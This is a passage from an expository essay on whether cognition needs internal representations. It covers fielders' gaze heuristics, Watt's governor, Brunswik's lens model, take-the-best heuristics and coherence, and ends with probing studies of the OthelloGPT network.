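| Stands 5 m too close | 0.60 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Starts 10 m too far back, runs forward at 2.5 m/s | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a steady rate for a fielder standing where the ball will land. If the rise slows down, the ball will land in front of the fielder, and if it speeds up, the ball will go overhead. A fielder who runs at a speed that keeps the rise steady will reach the landing point just as the ball does. Chapman proved in 1968 that this works for any parabolic flight, and psychologists call the strategy *optical acceleration cancellation*.

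Fielders can catch a ball without calculating tangents. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2006) explain in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching* that any way of running will work if it lets the angle of gaze keep rising without reaching 90 degrees. The angle would drop back towards zero if the ball were going to land in front of the fielder, and would pass 90 degrees if the ball were going overhead. If the ball is hit to one side, the fielder also moves in the direction the gaze has to turn. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder can use a simpler rule, the *gaze heuristic*, which is to look at the ball and run so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The ball's horizontal distance from the fielder then shrinks in proportion to its height, so both reach zero together.

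McLeod and colleagues filmed five cricketers who each caught 40 balls from a machine. The machine always sent the ball to the same place, but the cricketers did not learn to run there and wait. They were still moving just before the catch, averaging 1.45 metres a second in their first 12 catches and 1.62 in their last 12. This counts against the idea that fielders predict the landing point and go straight to it. But they might still predict the landing point repeatedly and aim to arrive just in time.

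Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren therefore tested the theories on ball flights for which they predict different movements by the fielder. Twelve Brown University baseball and softball players wore headsets and ran after virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths (Brown University, 2010). On those paths, a fielder who relied on a learned model of how balls fly should have run to the wrong place. The players instead ran backwards or forwards as the optical strategy requires, and Warren concluded that they did not need "a lot of heavy computation".

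Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, reached a different conclusion. They had people run after virtual footballs in simulated gravity that was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. Their predictive model combines visual angles with values for gravity and the ball's size, and keeps updating its estimates of where and when the ball will land. It fitted the runners' paths better than optical acceleration cancellation did. For instance, people running forward took more sharply curved paths in stronger gravity, a pattern the optical model did not produce even with extra adjustable parameters. The predictive model fitted best if runners gave the Earth's gravity a weight of 19% and the simulated gravity 81%.

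The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In normal gravity the predictive model and the optical strategy lead to almost identical paths, so the Brown experiment could not have separated them, though it does count against a single calculation made from the start of the ball's flight. The gravity experiment may have encouraged prediction, because the ball always disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and the runners had to press a button when they thought it had arrived. They also judged that larger balls would arrive sooner, which they would not have done if they had relied only on tau. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* describes other experiments in which people depended mostly on prediction when they could not see the ball. The evidence therefore favours a mixture, in which people use what they see while the ball is visible and fall back on what they know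 when it is not.

The optical strategy also does not account for fielders' early decision about whether to run at all. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) point out in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that whether a ball is catchable is an affordance, since it depends on how fast the fielder can run. Cancelling optical acceleration guides a fielder to balls within reach but does not identify which balls are within reach.

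### Robots, a steam engine and an evolved agent

Brooks applied a similar idea to robots in the 1980s. Most mobile robots of the time built a map from their sensor readings, planned a route on it and then moved. Brooks built his robots' control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors and producing a complete behaviour. The lowest layer made the robot avoid obstacles, the next made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the lower ones kept working if the higher ones failed.

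One of these robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its arm started to reach whenever its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers. Once Herbert had lined itself up with a can, it used its own position in place of a record, and no part of it sent the arm a message that a can was there. But it is debatable whether Herbert lacked representations. Its wheels usually stopped because a can was in front of it, and this correlation helps explain how it collected cans, so on Shea's theory the "wheels stopped" signal may well represent a can within reach.

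The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the case against representation with a much older machine, the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. At a steady speed, the angle $\phi$ between each arm and the spindle satisfies

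$$\cos\phi=\frac{g}{l\omega^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arm and $\omega$ is the spindle's rate of turning in radians per second. Arms 30 centimetres long hang at about 34 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and at about 53 degrees when it turns 70 times.

Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary one that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target and calculates how far to move the valve. Watt's governor has no such steps. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other, and the formula relating them holds only once both have settled. Van Gelder thought "representation" was too crude a word for this relationship, which differential equations describe exactly.

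William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed. The valve has to respond to the engine's speed, but only the arms move it, so their angle stands in for the speed. This fits a definition from the AI pioneer Allen Newell, on which X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour thereby depends on Y. It even seems to fit van Gelder's own definition, which requires a general scheme linking one set of states to another. Golonka, who had long admired van Gelder's argument, conceded in the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel might be right.

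The disagreement matters most when the speed changes. If the spindle suddenly goes from 60 to 70 turns a minute, the arms take a moment to rise. On Bechtel's reading, their angle of 34 degrees briefly misrepresents the speed, while on van Gelder's the delay is part of how the engine and governor settle down. Both would use the same equations to predict what happens. Bechtel's reading explains why an engineer connects the valve to the arms. The beliefs that Virgo and colleagues' theorem lets an observer attribute to any successful regulator don't explain this. But Bechtel's reading depends on a very undemanding idea of representation.

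Randall Beer looked for representations in an agent controlled by a small neural network, which he produced by simulated evolution instead of designing it in detail. The agent moved left and right beneath falling objects, and its task was to catch circles and avoid diamonds using seven distance sensors. A successful agent first centred itself under the object, then moved from side to side, and finally either stayed under it or moved away. The side-to-side movement made the two shapes affect the sensors differently. Beer did not find an internal state that meant "circle", and he explained the agent's choice by analysing how the network, the body and the object interacted over time as one system.

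In 2012, Marco Mirolli found that some similar agents could do well on a task of this kind with no internal states. When he made the task harder, the successful agents did develop internal states that he was willing to call representations. The lack of representations in the simpler agents may therefore reflect the task more than cognition in general.

### Absent, possible and abstract things

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had raised this objection in 1994. They accepted that the robots and the governor might manage without representations, but pointed out that each could sense whatever it was dealing with. They called other tasks *representation-hungry*. Some of these involve things a person can't currently sense, as when someone remembers a childhood home, plans tomorrow's coffee or imagines a holiday that never happens. Others involve things that can be sensed but have no obvious feature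 in common. For example, nothing about the look of a ring, a robe and a staff reveals that all of them belong to the Pope.

Clark and Toribio also described macaques that avoid fighting any monkey they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she may come to its aid. They still avoid fighting it long after the grooming has ended, which suggests that they have stored something about it. Clark and Toribio left open the possibility of an explanation without representations, but said that nobody had yet provided one.

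Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, tried to outline an account of remembering and planning without internal representations. They combined Gibson's affordances with *enactivism*, which traces cognition to the activity by which living things keep themselves going. On their view, remembering and planning are activities that extend over time, in which a skilled person responds to many related affordances, rather than calculations on stand-ins inside the head. Someone planning a holiday, for instance, might check train times, ask a friend about dates and book a room, and each step makes the next one possible. Kiverstein and Rietveld hold that such abilities developed gradually out of simpler ones, and that our ancestors never needed to start storing internal representations.

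The ecological account is more plausible for planning a holiday than for idly remembering one. Kiverstein and Rietveld themselves give the example of someone who remembers the walls of a childhood home as blue when they were green. They say that living things have norms of their own, because some interactions help keep them alive and others harm them. But thinking that the walls were blue may do no harm. A photograph or a sibling could correct the mistake, so the norm might come from shared practices of remembering. The theory would still have to explain what the person got wrong before anyone corrected it.

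Facchin argues that the objection should never have arisen, because it wrongly assumes that the environment generally provides no information about absent or abstract things. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at an airport 60 kilometres from Milan and finds her way to the cathedral for the first time. She has no mental map of the city, but she has signs, a phone and people to ask. Similarly, bartenders line up different glasses to keep track of orders, some wasps mark places they have already visited with a chemical, and robots with no memory have learned to navigate T-shaped mazes by using their position relative to the walls.

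These examples show that a task can concern something absent without requiring a record of it in the head. Facchin does not claim that this holds for every such task, and the examples do not show that it does. He sets aside dreaming, for example, as an exceptional case. In several of his examples there is still a representation, but it is outside the head. If someone has turned a sign at the station the wrong way, the sign is inaccurate, and Benedetta will get lost because of it.

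### Neural activity as an ecological representation

Golonka and Wilson take the objection more seriously. Unlike most ecological psychologists, they are willing to talk about representations. They apply Newell's definition twice. A pattern in light or sound designates a property of the world for an animal, and the neural activity it causes designates that pattern for the systems that control movement. As evidence, they cite a study of how infants' brains respond to approaching objects. The infants did better at the task when their brain activity followed the visual information more closely. Golonka and Wilson acknowledge that such studies are rare.

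They then distinguish *controlling* an action from *selecting* one. Control needs up-to-date information. Experienced drivers who mime steering without a car, for example, often make movements that would crash a real one. Selection can depend on things that are not there. Someone who sees a door marked "Danger: Bear Inside" receives no light from the bear, but the sign can reactivate the neural activity that the spoken word "bear" has often caused. This activity can lead the person to choose to run away, but they still need to see the ground to control their running.

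Golonka and Wilson claim that physical law gives these representations their content, and that an animal can detect its own errors because it encounters the mismatch when it acts. This account works well for control, since a fielder who relies on the wrong visual pattern ends up in the wrong place and can learn to use a better one. It works less well for the warning about the bear. The light from the sign specifies the sign, and the neural activity stands in for the sound of a word, so both would be the same if the room were empty. A person who runs away never finds out whether there was a bear. The warning is false because a convention connects the word to bears, and no physical law supplies that convention.

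### Failing without being wrong

A control strategy can fail even if nothing in it is true or false. If a fielder runs too slowly and the ball drops in front, the fielder has failed to keep the angle of gaze rising, but the angle was not a mistaken claim about the ball. A fielder who expects normal gravity when gravity is stronger overestimates the time left, and that estimate seems inaccurate. Even so, Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards treating the value for gravity in their model as a description of the constraints on vision, not as something the brain represents.

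The thermostat beside the lamp shows how the views differ.

| View | What has gone wrong | Is any state inaccurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson | The strip's temperature no longer specifies the room's | No |
| Van Gelder | The device and the room settle at the wrong temperature | No |
| Bechtel | The strip stands in for the room's temperature but does not match it | Yes |
| Kiverstein and Rietveld | The device fails by its owner's standards, as it has none of its own | Only by its owner's standards |
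| Golonka and Wilson | The device relies on a variable that does not specify the room's temperature | Yes, but the device cannot detect it |

Those who answer "no" can still distinguish the lamp from McCarthy's stuck valve, because the two faults disturb different links in the loop of sensing and acting. An engineer can find and repair either fault without deciding whether the strip was mistaken. The person who remembers blue walls is harder to describe in this way, because every link between that person and their present surroundings may be working perfectly, and the house may no longer exist.

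## Heuristics that fit their environments

Gibson explained much of what animals do by the information around them. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, reached a related view in *The Psychology of Thinking* by considering an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep ridge at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant, so its path is crooked and hard to describe. Simon imagined that a friend who saw a drawing of the path, without being told what had made it, might guess a skier on a rocky slope, a boat sailing upwind between shoals, or even a student searching for a proof in geometry.

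In Simon's example, an ant walking home across a beach has only a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there, so most of the complexity in its path comes from the beach. Simon thought that a machine of similar size, with similar senses and a few rules such as "climb steep slopes at an angle", might behave in much the same way. He also claimed that a human being, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that human behaviour looks complex mainly because the environment is.

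Simon limited this claim to thinking, and he preferred to count a person's memory as part of the environment. Counting memory this way narrows the claim a great deal, because what a doctor or chess player remembers explains much of their behavior. The claim then covers only the mechanisms that search and use those memories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that in 1955 Herbert Simon asked economists to study behaviour that suits both the abilities organisms actually have and the environments they live in. He later compared abilities and environments to the two blades of a pair of scissors. One of his examples was *satisficing*, as when someone looking for a house decides what would be good enough and takes the first house that meets that standard. Satisficing is a *heuristic*, a simple rule that ignores some of the available information and succeeds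 only in suitable environments.

### Brunswik's lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model* describes how well a judge fits an environment. People often have to judge something they cannot observe, such as a patient's intelligence, from *cues* they can observe. In the model, these cues are like a lens between the judge and the thing judged. A cue's *ecological validity* is how well it predicts that thing in a particular environment, often measured as a correlation. A lit window is a valid cue that someone is home on a street where people turn off the lights when they leave, but not on a street where they use timers.

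The Brunswik Society (2025) describes a study that Kenneth Hammond published in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots. Hammond measured each psychologist's *achievement*, the correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test. The median was 0.47.

In 1964, Ledyard Tucker published an equation that divides achievement, $r_a$, into parts:

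$$r_a=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- **The environment, $R_e$.** This is the correlation between the true values and the best prediction that a weighted sum of the cues can give.
- **The judge, $R_s$.** This is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It is low if the judge weighs the same cues differently from one case to the next.
- **The match, $G$.** This is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge relies on the cues that matter in this environment.
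- **The remainder, $C$.** This is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices something relevant that a weighted sum misses, such as a meaningful combination of cues.

The equation works because the residuals from a best-fitting weighted sum of the cues are uncorrelated with the cues. The weighted sums therefore can't correlate with the residuals, so any correlation must be between the weighted sums or between the residuals.

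Suppose $G$ is 0.9, $R_e$ is 0.8, $R_s$ is 0.7 and $C$ is 0. Achievement is then $0.9\times0.8\times0.7\approx0.50$. Learning to weigh the cues perfectly would raise the judge's achievement only to 0.56. Applying the same imperfect weights with complete consistency would raise it to 0.72, so a formula that copies the judge's weights would do better than the judge. No weighted sum of these cues could achieve more than 0.80, because the environment sets that limit. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics for 259 task environments from 78 papers and found fairly high achievement on average.

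High achievement does not guarantee accuracy. The strip in the thermostat beside the lamp is always six degrees warmer than the room, so its temperature correlates perfectly with the room's. A psychologist who overestimated every patient's IQ by 20 points could also have an achievement of 1.

### Which city is larger?

The lens model describes a judge's use of cues by a weighted sum, but people may not do any weighing. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a simpler procedure for deciding which of two things is greater. They called it *take-the-best*:

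1. If you have heard of only one of the two, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. Otherwise, look at the most valid cue.
3. If it favours one of them, choose that one and stop.
4. If it does not, move on to the next most valid cue. If no cue favours either, guess.

They tested it on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine yes-or-no cues. Here a cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city, among pairs in which one city has the feature and the other does not. For example, in 87% of pairs where only one city has a football team in the top league, that city is larger. Someone who has heard of both Hamburg and Cologne would go through these cues in order:

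| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Former exposition site | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Top-league football team | 87% | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | Yes | No |
| One-letter number-plate code | 75% | No | Yes |

The search stops at the fifth cue and gives the correct answer, Hamburg, which had 1.65 million people to Cologne's 0.95 million. The number-plate cue favours Cologne, but take-the-best never gets to it. The other three cues are the same for both cities. A person using *tallying*, which means counting all the cues in each city's favour, would find five for each and have to guess.

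Take-the-best wrongly picks Dortmund as larger than Essen, which was in fact slightly larger. Both cities had been exposition sites, but only Dortmund had a top-league team.

The rule about names can make ignorance useful. Students at the University of Chicago had heard of the larger city in about 80% of the pairs in which they recognised only one. Suppose someone recognises half of the cities and knows nothing else about them. They will recognise exactly one city in about half of all pairs and be right in 80% of those. In the other half, they guess. Their overall score is

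$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.5=65\%$$

Someone who recognised every name but knew nothing else would have to guess which city was larger every time and would score 50%. Recognising only some of the names helps only if larger cities tend to be more familiar, so someone who had memorised half the names at random would get no benefit.

*Simple heuristics* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes a similar procedure for an urgent decision, classifying heart-attack patients as high or low risk. It uses at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and heart rhythm. It can end after the first question, and it ignores how far a patient is above or below each cut-off.

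### Fitting the past and predicting new cases

Gigerenzer and his colleagues expected take-the-best to be slightly less accurate than *multiple regression*, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights for a set of cues. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a 1999 study in which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the methods on 20 data sets. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from part of the data and then predicted the rest.

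Regression was best at fitting the data it had learned from, but on new data take-the-best was the most accurate on average, followed by tallying and then regression. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the others. Before hearing these results, experienced decision theorists had usually guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

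More powerful methods also often did no better than take-the-best on the German cities. In 2003, Chater and colleagues found that take-the-best matched or beat a neural network and three other learning methods when all the methods were trained on up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they were trained on more. Brighton pointed out that the test cities included the training cities, which helps methods that fit their training data closely. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best beat the other methods at every training size.

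Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's average squared error into three parts:

$$\text{total error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

*Bias* is the distance between the truth and the method's average answer across all the samples it might have learned from. *Variance* is how much its answers change from one sample to another. *Noise* is unpredictable variation that no method can remove.

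Suppose a room is at 20°C and the only thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. One person estimates the temperature by averaging several readings. Another ignores the thermometer and always says 18, because most rooms are about that warm. A third takes the midpoint between 18 and the average reading. The table shows their average squared errors.

| Method | 2 readings | 10 readings | 100 readings |
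|---|---|---|---|
| Average the readings | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Always say 18 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Take the midpoint | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.04 |

Averaging the thermometer's readings has no bias, but with two readings its variance is so high that ignoring the thermometer is better. With ten readings, averaging is better.

Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how cues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that recalculates each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. The second version accounts for the overlap and fits past data better, but it has fewer pairs to estimate validity from as the search goes on, so its cue order depends more on chance. Take-the-best made better predictions on real data, and in artificial environments almost all of the difference between the two came from variance.

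Three conditions favour take-the-best, for different reasons:

- **Steeply falling weights.** If the best weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues can never outvote an earlier one, so take-the-best and the weighted sum always agree. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the later cues can outvote the first.
- **Overlapping cues.** If later cues mostly repeat what the first one indicates, little is lost by ignoring them.
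- **Few or noisy observations.** These increase variance, which does more harm to flexible methods.

Steeply falling cue weights do not guarantee that take-the-best will succeed. In one artificial environment with such weights and uncorrelated cues, the heuristic had no bias but still predicted less well than the version that recalculates validities.

### Choosing a heuristic

If a heuristic works only in some environments, an agent seems to need to know its environment before choosing a heuristic. That knowledge might be as hard to get as the weights that the heuristic ignores. To use take-the-best, an agent also needs a ranking of cues by validity. In their original contest, Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed that people already had this ranking.

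Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that an agent's situation often narrows the choice of heuristic. For example, the rule of choosing the name you have heard of is no use if you have heard of both players in a tennis match. A red deer stag deciding whether to fight a rival uses cues in the order they become available. He listens to the rival's roar, then walks alongside him, and only then locks antlers. Someone who doesn't know which cues are best can keep checking cues until two favour the same option. Gigerenzer and Brighton admit that researchers are far from understanding the whole process.

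Evolution or learning could also fit a heuristic to an environment without the agent representing anything about that environment's structure. A fielder can use the gaze heuristic without knowing why it works. This explanation is convincing for familiar tasks with regular feedback, but less so for a new environment, where an agent may keep using a rule that no longer works because nothing in the rule indicates when to stop.

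### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

A different objection accepts that heuristics succeed but disputes the reason. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), argue that ignoring information is not what helps. They start with *ridge regression*, which chooses weights $w$ to minimise

$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\theta\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $X$ contains the cues and $y$ the correct answers. The first term penalises errors on past cases, and the second penalises large weights. In Bayesian terms, the second term is a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the data, in this case that the weights are probably close to zero. A larger $\theta$ means a stronger prior. If $\theta$ is zero, the method is ordinary regression.

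Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the direction of each cue is known, for example that having a top-league team is never evidence that a city is smaller. As the prior becomes stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and their ratios approach one. Shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't change which city has the larger weighted sum, so only the ratios affect the choice. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the method is tallying, whatever the data. They derived take-the-best in a similar way from another model, whose prior suppresses the overlap between cues.

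Regression and heuristics are therefore the two ends of a range. Parpart and colleagues tested methods across this range on the same 20 data sets, and intermediate methods always did best. The midpoint method in the thermometer example does well with two or ten readings for the same reason. When the direction of each cue was known in advance, ordinary regression beat tallying. Much of tallying's usual advantage may therefore come from knowing which way each cue points, which is itself knowledge of the environment.

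This is strong evidence against the claim that throwing information away is an advantage in itself, but weaker evidence against using heuristics. Parpart and colleagues accept that the methods in between may take too much computation for a brain, in which case heuristics could be efficient approximations to them. They also tried many strengths of prior to see which predicted best, whereas an agent has to choose one before it knows the answers. A Bayesian agent that chooses its prior badly has much the same problem as someone who uses the wrong heuristic.

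Recent work tries to combine the two approaches. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) studies people who watched parts of a device activate and had to work out which parts affected which. A model that compared simple counts of events, instead of calculating exact probabilities, matched their judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics did. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that an agent can rationally stop after a few good cues if it is unsure how reliable its cues are. Under strict conditions, the resulting policy makes the same choices as take-the-best. Parpart and colleagues could answer that such an agent should give doubtful cues less weight instead of ignoring them.

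*Free Energy Heuristics* proposes language models as an unusually clean test of its theory. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) instead uses them to generate large numbers of tasks meant to reflect the statistics of everyday environments. It then trains other models on these tasks and compares the results with human learning and decisions. The trained models adapt to the statistics of the tasks, so nobody has to design a heuristic for each task.

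This approach uses training to choose a heuristic that fits the environment. However, the comparison mainly tests theories about people, and the models are fitted to environments as language models describe them. If those descriptions exaggerate how often cities with top-league football teams are larger, for example, a model trained on them will rely too much on football teams when judging city size. Few researchers have tested whether artificial agents change their heuristics appropriately when the environment changes.

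### Consistent and wrong

Some variants of take-the-best can violate *transitivity*, the rule that someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Whether this makes them irrational depends on the standard used to judge them. Hammond (1996) distinguished *coherence*, the agreement of judgements with one another as logic and probability require, from *correspondence*, their agreement with the facts. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) explains Hammond's claim that researchers' conclusions about how competent people are depend on which standard the researchers choose.

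Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), illustrate the difference between coherence and accuracy with beliefs about AIDS. One person thinks there is a 99% chance that HIV is not the cause and a 1% chance that it is. These beliefs are coherent but badly wrong. A similar belief within the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Another person thinks there is a 99.9% chance that HIV is the cause and a 1% chance that it is not. These probabilities add up to 100.9%, so the beliefs are incoherent, but they are much closer to the truth.

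HIV does cause AIDS, so the squared errors of the coherent person's two probabilities add up to 1.96, and those of the incoherent person's to about 0.0001. The incoherent person could reduce their total error, whether or not HIV were the cause, by lowering both probabilities by 0.45 percentage points, to 99.45% and 0.55%. Incoherent probabilities can always be improved in this way, but in this case the improvement is very small.

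Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that incoherence costs people money. Suppose someone would choose lottery ticket A over ticket B but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader could sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving them $2 poorer. In theory, the trader could repeat this indefinitely. Among 1,036 articles on such preference reversals, Arkes and colleagues found only four that tested whether people lost money. In one, a third of people's choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5% after nine.

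They conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence does lasting harm, and they acknowledge that this is not evidence that it does none. The trading experiments can also support the opposite view, because people became more coherent when incoherence cost them money, which suggests that coherence was worth having.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) directly compared coherence with accuracy by asking 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They measured whether each person's probabilities were consistent with one another and how well those probabilities matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The study covered one topic and an unusual group, so it does not show that consistency and accuracy are generally unrelated.

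Arkes and colleagues also argue that incoherent choices can be the best ones. In a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer, an animal must avoid both starving and being eaten. Patch A is safe but has little food, B is slightly risky and has a little more, and C is as risky as B but has much more. At moderate energy reserves, the animal does best to prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C. This is probably because it can put off taking risks if it can always go back to C, but not if it has only B to fall back on. A defender of coherence could call these preferences consistent by treating "A with C available later" and "A with B available later" as different options, but coherence would then depend on how the options are described, which requires knowing about the animal's environment.

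In other settings, coherence is a useful sign of accuracy. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues note earlier findings that combined probability estimates can become more accurate when more coherent judges are given more weight. An agent can also check coherence without access to the facts. Someone who notices that their probabilities add up to 100.9% knows that at least one of them is wrong, though not which one. The person who is 99% sure that HIV is harmless has no such warning and would need outside evidence to discover the error.

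## What the internal states of trained networks track

Psychologists have to infer which cues people rely on from the judgements those people make, but researchers can record and change every internal state of a trained neural network, because each state is a list of numbers. They have done this most thoroughly with a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes two studies of this network as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop models of the world.

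Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as E3 or D6. They didn't give the network the rules or any indication that there was a board.

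The network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then trained another network without the games that open on one particular square, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This network's predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it could not simply have memorised games.

That leaves open how the network does it. Researchers use four tests, which support different claims.

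| Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Train a probe to read a feature from the network's internal states | The states carry information about the feature |
| Compare the probe's score with untrained networks and simpler inputs | The network's training put the information into that form |
| Alter the states and see whether behaviour changes as predicted | The network uses the information |
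| Change the environment or the task | The network tracks structure that holds beyond its training examples |

### Reading the board

After each move, every layer of the Othello network produces 512 numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate classifier that learns to predict some feature from them. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer. A probe with an extra layer of its own misclassified as few as 1.7%. The same kind of probe, trained on a network with random weights, misclassified about 26%.

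*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong feature. When the researchers labelled discs "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time.

To see why the labels matter, suppose one activation is +1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. Then +1 means black on black's turns and white on white's turns. A linear probe for "black" gives that activation the same weight on every turn, so it is right on one player's turns and wrong on the other's. The probe with an extra layer could combine the activation with a signal for whose turn it was, so part of the computation of the disc's color took place in the probe.

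This is a general danger with powerful probes, because they can learn a task that the network has not learned. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels as a check. If the probe learns those well too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

### What the input already gives away

A probe can also score well because the feature is obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a *floor*, the best prediction from some simple description of the input, and a *ceiling*, the best prediction from the whole input:

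$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

For Othello, Garg's floor is based on which player placed each disc and ignores later changes of colour. It identifies black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy. The original linear probe reached 74% in Garg's comparison, so it gave no evidence that the network kept track of discs changing colour. When the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, the floor is 81% and a linear probe reaches 99%.

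Garg also re-examined well-known probes of Llama-2 and similar language models. The scores for places are shares of variation explained, and the other scores are accuracies.

| What the probe reads | Floor from the text alone | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
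| A user's age, gender, education or social status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

Place names in New York often contain boroughs and street numbers, so the probe's score is no evidence that the language model has a map of the city. The evidence for a map is stronger at world scale. Fragments of place names explain 61% of the variation in coordinates, and the published probes recovered roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the rest.

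The result for truth is the most convincing, because wording that reveals the answer in number comparisons does not help with translations. The test is uninformative for users' attributes, because the conversations were written to reveal those attributes, and a simple count of words and phrases predicts them about as well as the probe does.

### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can accurately decode information that the network does not use. To test whether the network used the board state, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves. Predictions made without the adjustment averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same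 altered boards.

The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and so could not have appeared in the network's training. It left an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues got similar results more simply, by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

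These edits let researchers induce a chosen misrepresentation. If the moves so far have put a white disc on a square but the altered activations indicate a black one, the network predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were black. This is the error one would expect from the inaccurate state, and Shea takes representations to explain failures in this way.

The edits usually have to cover several layers, because if researchers change only one, later layers can draw on activations from earlier moves and partly restore the original board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* points out that changing one layer still has some effect, and suggests that several layers both build and use the record of the board. The network may not store the board in any single place.

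### Many local rules

Later work examined how the network computes its representation of the board. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is crude because the neuron can fire even when B4 is already "theirs", and other neurons have to correct the result. The rule also applies only to that row.

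Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from a short series of questions about the board. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the questions explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced those neurons with the corresponding rules, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons.

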